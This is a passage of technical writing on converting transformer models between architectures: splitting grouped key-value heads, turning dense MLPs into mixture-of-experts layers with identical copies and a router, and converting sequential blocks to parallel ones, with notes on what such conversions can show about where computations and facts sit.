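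The reverse conversion avoids this problem because giving every head its own copy of its group's key and value matrices leaves the model's output unchanged. The copies can then diverge during further training, and researchers can measure whether individual heads become more or less important.

A dense model can also become a mixture-of-experts model without any initial change in its output. The researcher replaces each MLP, E, with several identical copies and adds a new router. If the weights of the selected experts sum to one, the new layer computes

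Σᵢ gᵢE(z) = E(z)

The two copies therefore have the same layerwise results at the start, and any later difference must come from further training one with a router and the other without.

Researchers have also converted sequential blocks to parallel ones. *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) describes parallel versions of BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, both with 24 layers, initialized from the sequential models' weights. It also reports that attention's write is short compared with the stream in every layer of RoBERTa-Large, so the MLP's input changes little without it. These lengths were measured layer by layer, but they don't show where a computation happens.

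*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) measures the effect of the missing input more directly. It compares the MLP's output with and without attention's write in its input, for every layer of a sequential model. Layers where the output barely changes are the best candidates for conversion to parallel blocks. These differences, like the results of Kim, Na and colleagues' experiment cutting this path in GPT-2, may overstate how much a model trained with parallel blocks would lose.

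Any converted model has this limitation, because it inherits the layers of the original. If facts are still easiest to restore at layer 15 after conversion, the model may have kept what it learned before. If the location shifts in the converted copy but not in the unchanged one, either the new design or the disruption of conversion must have caused the shift.
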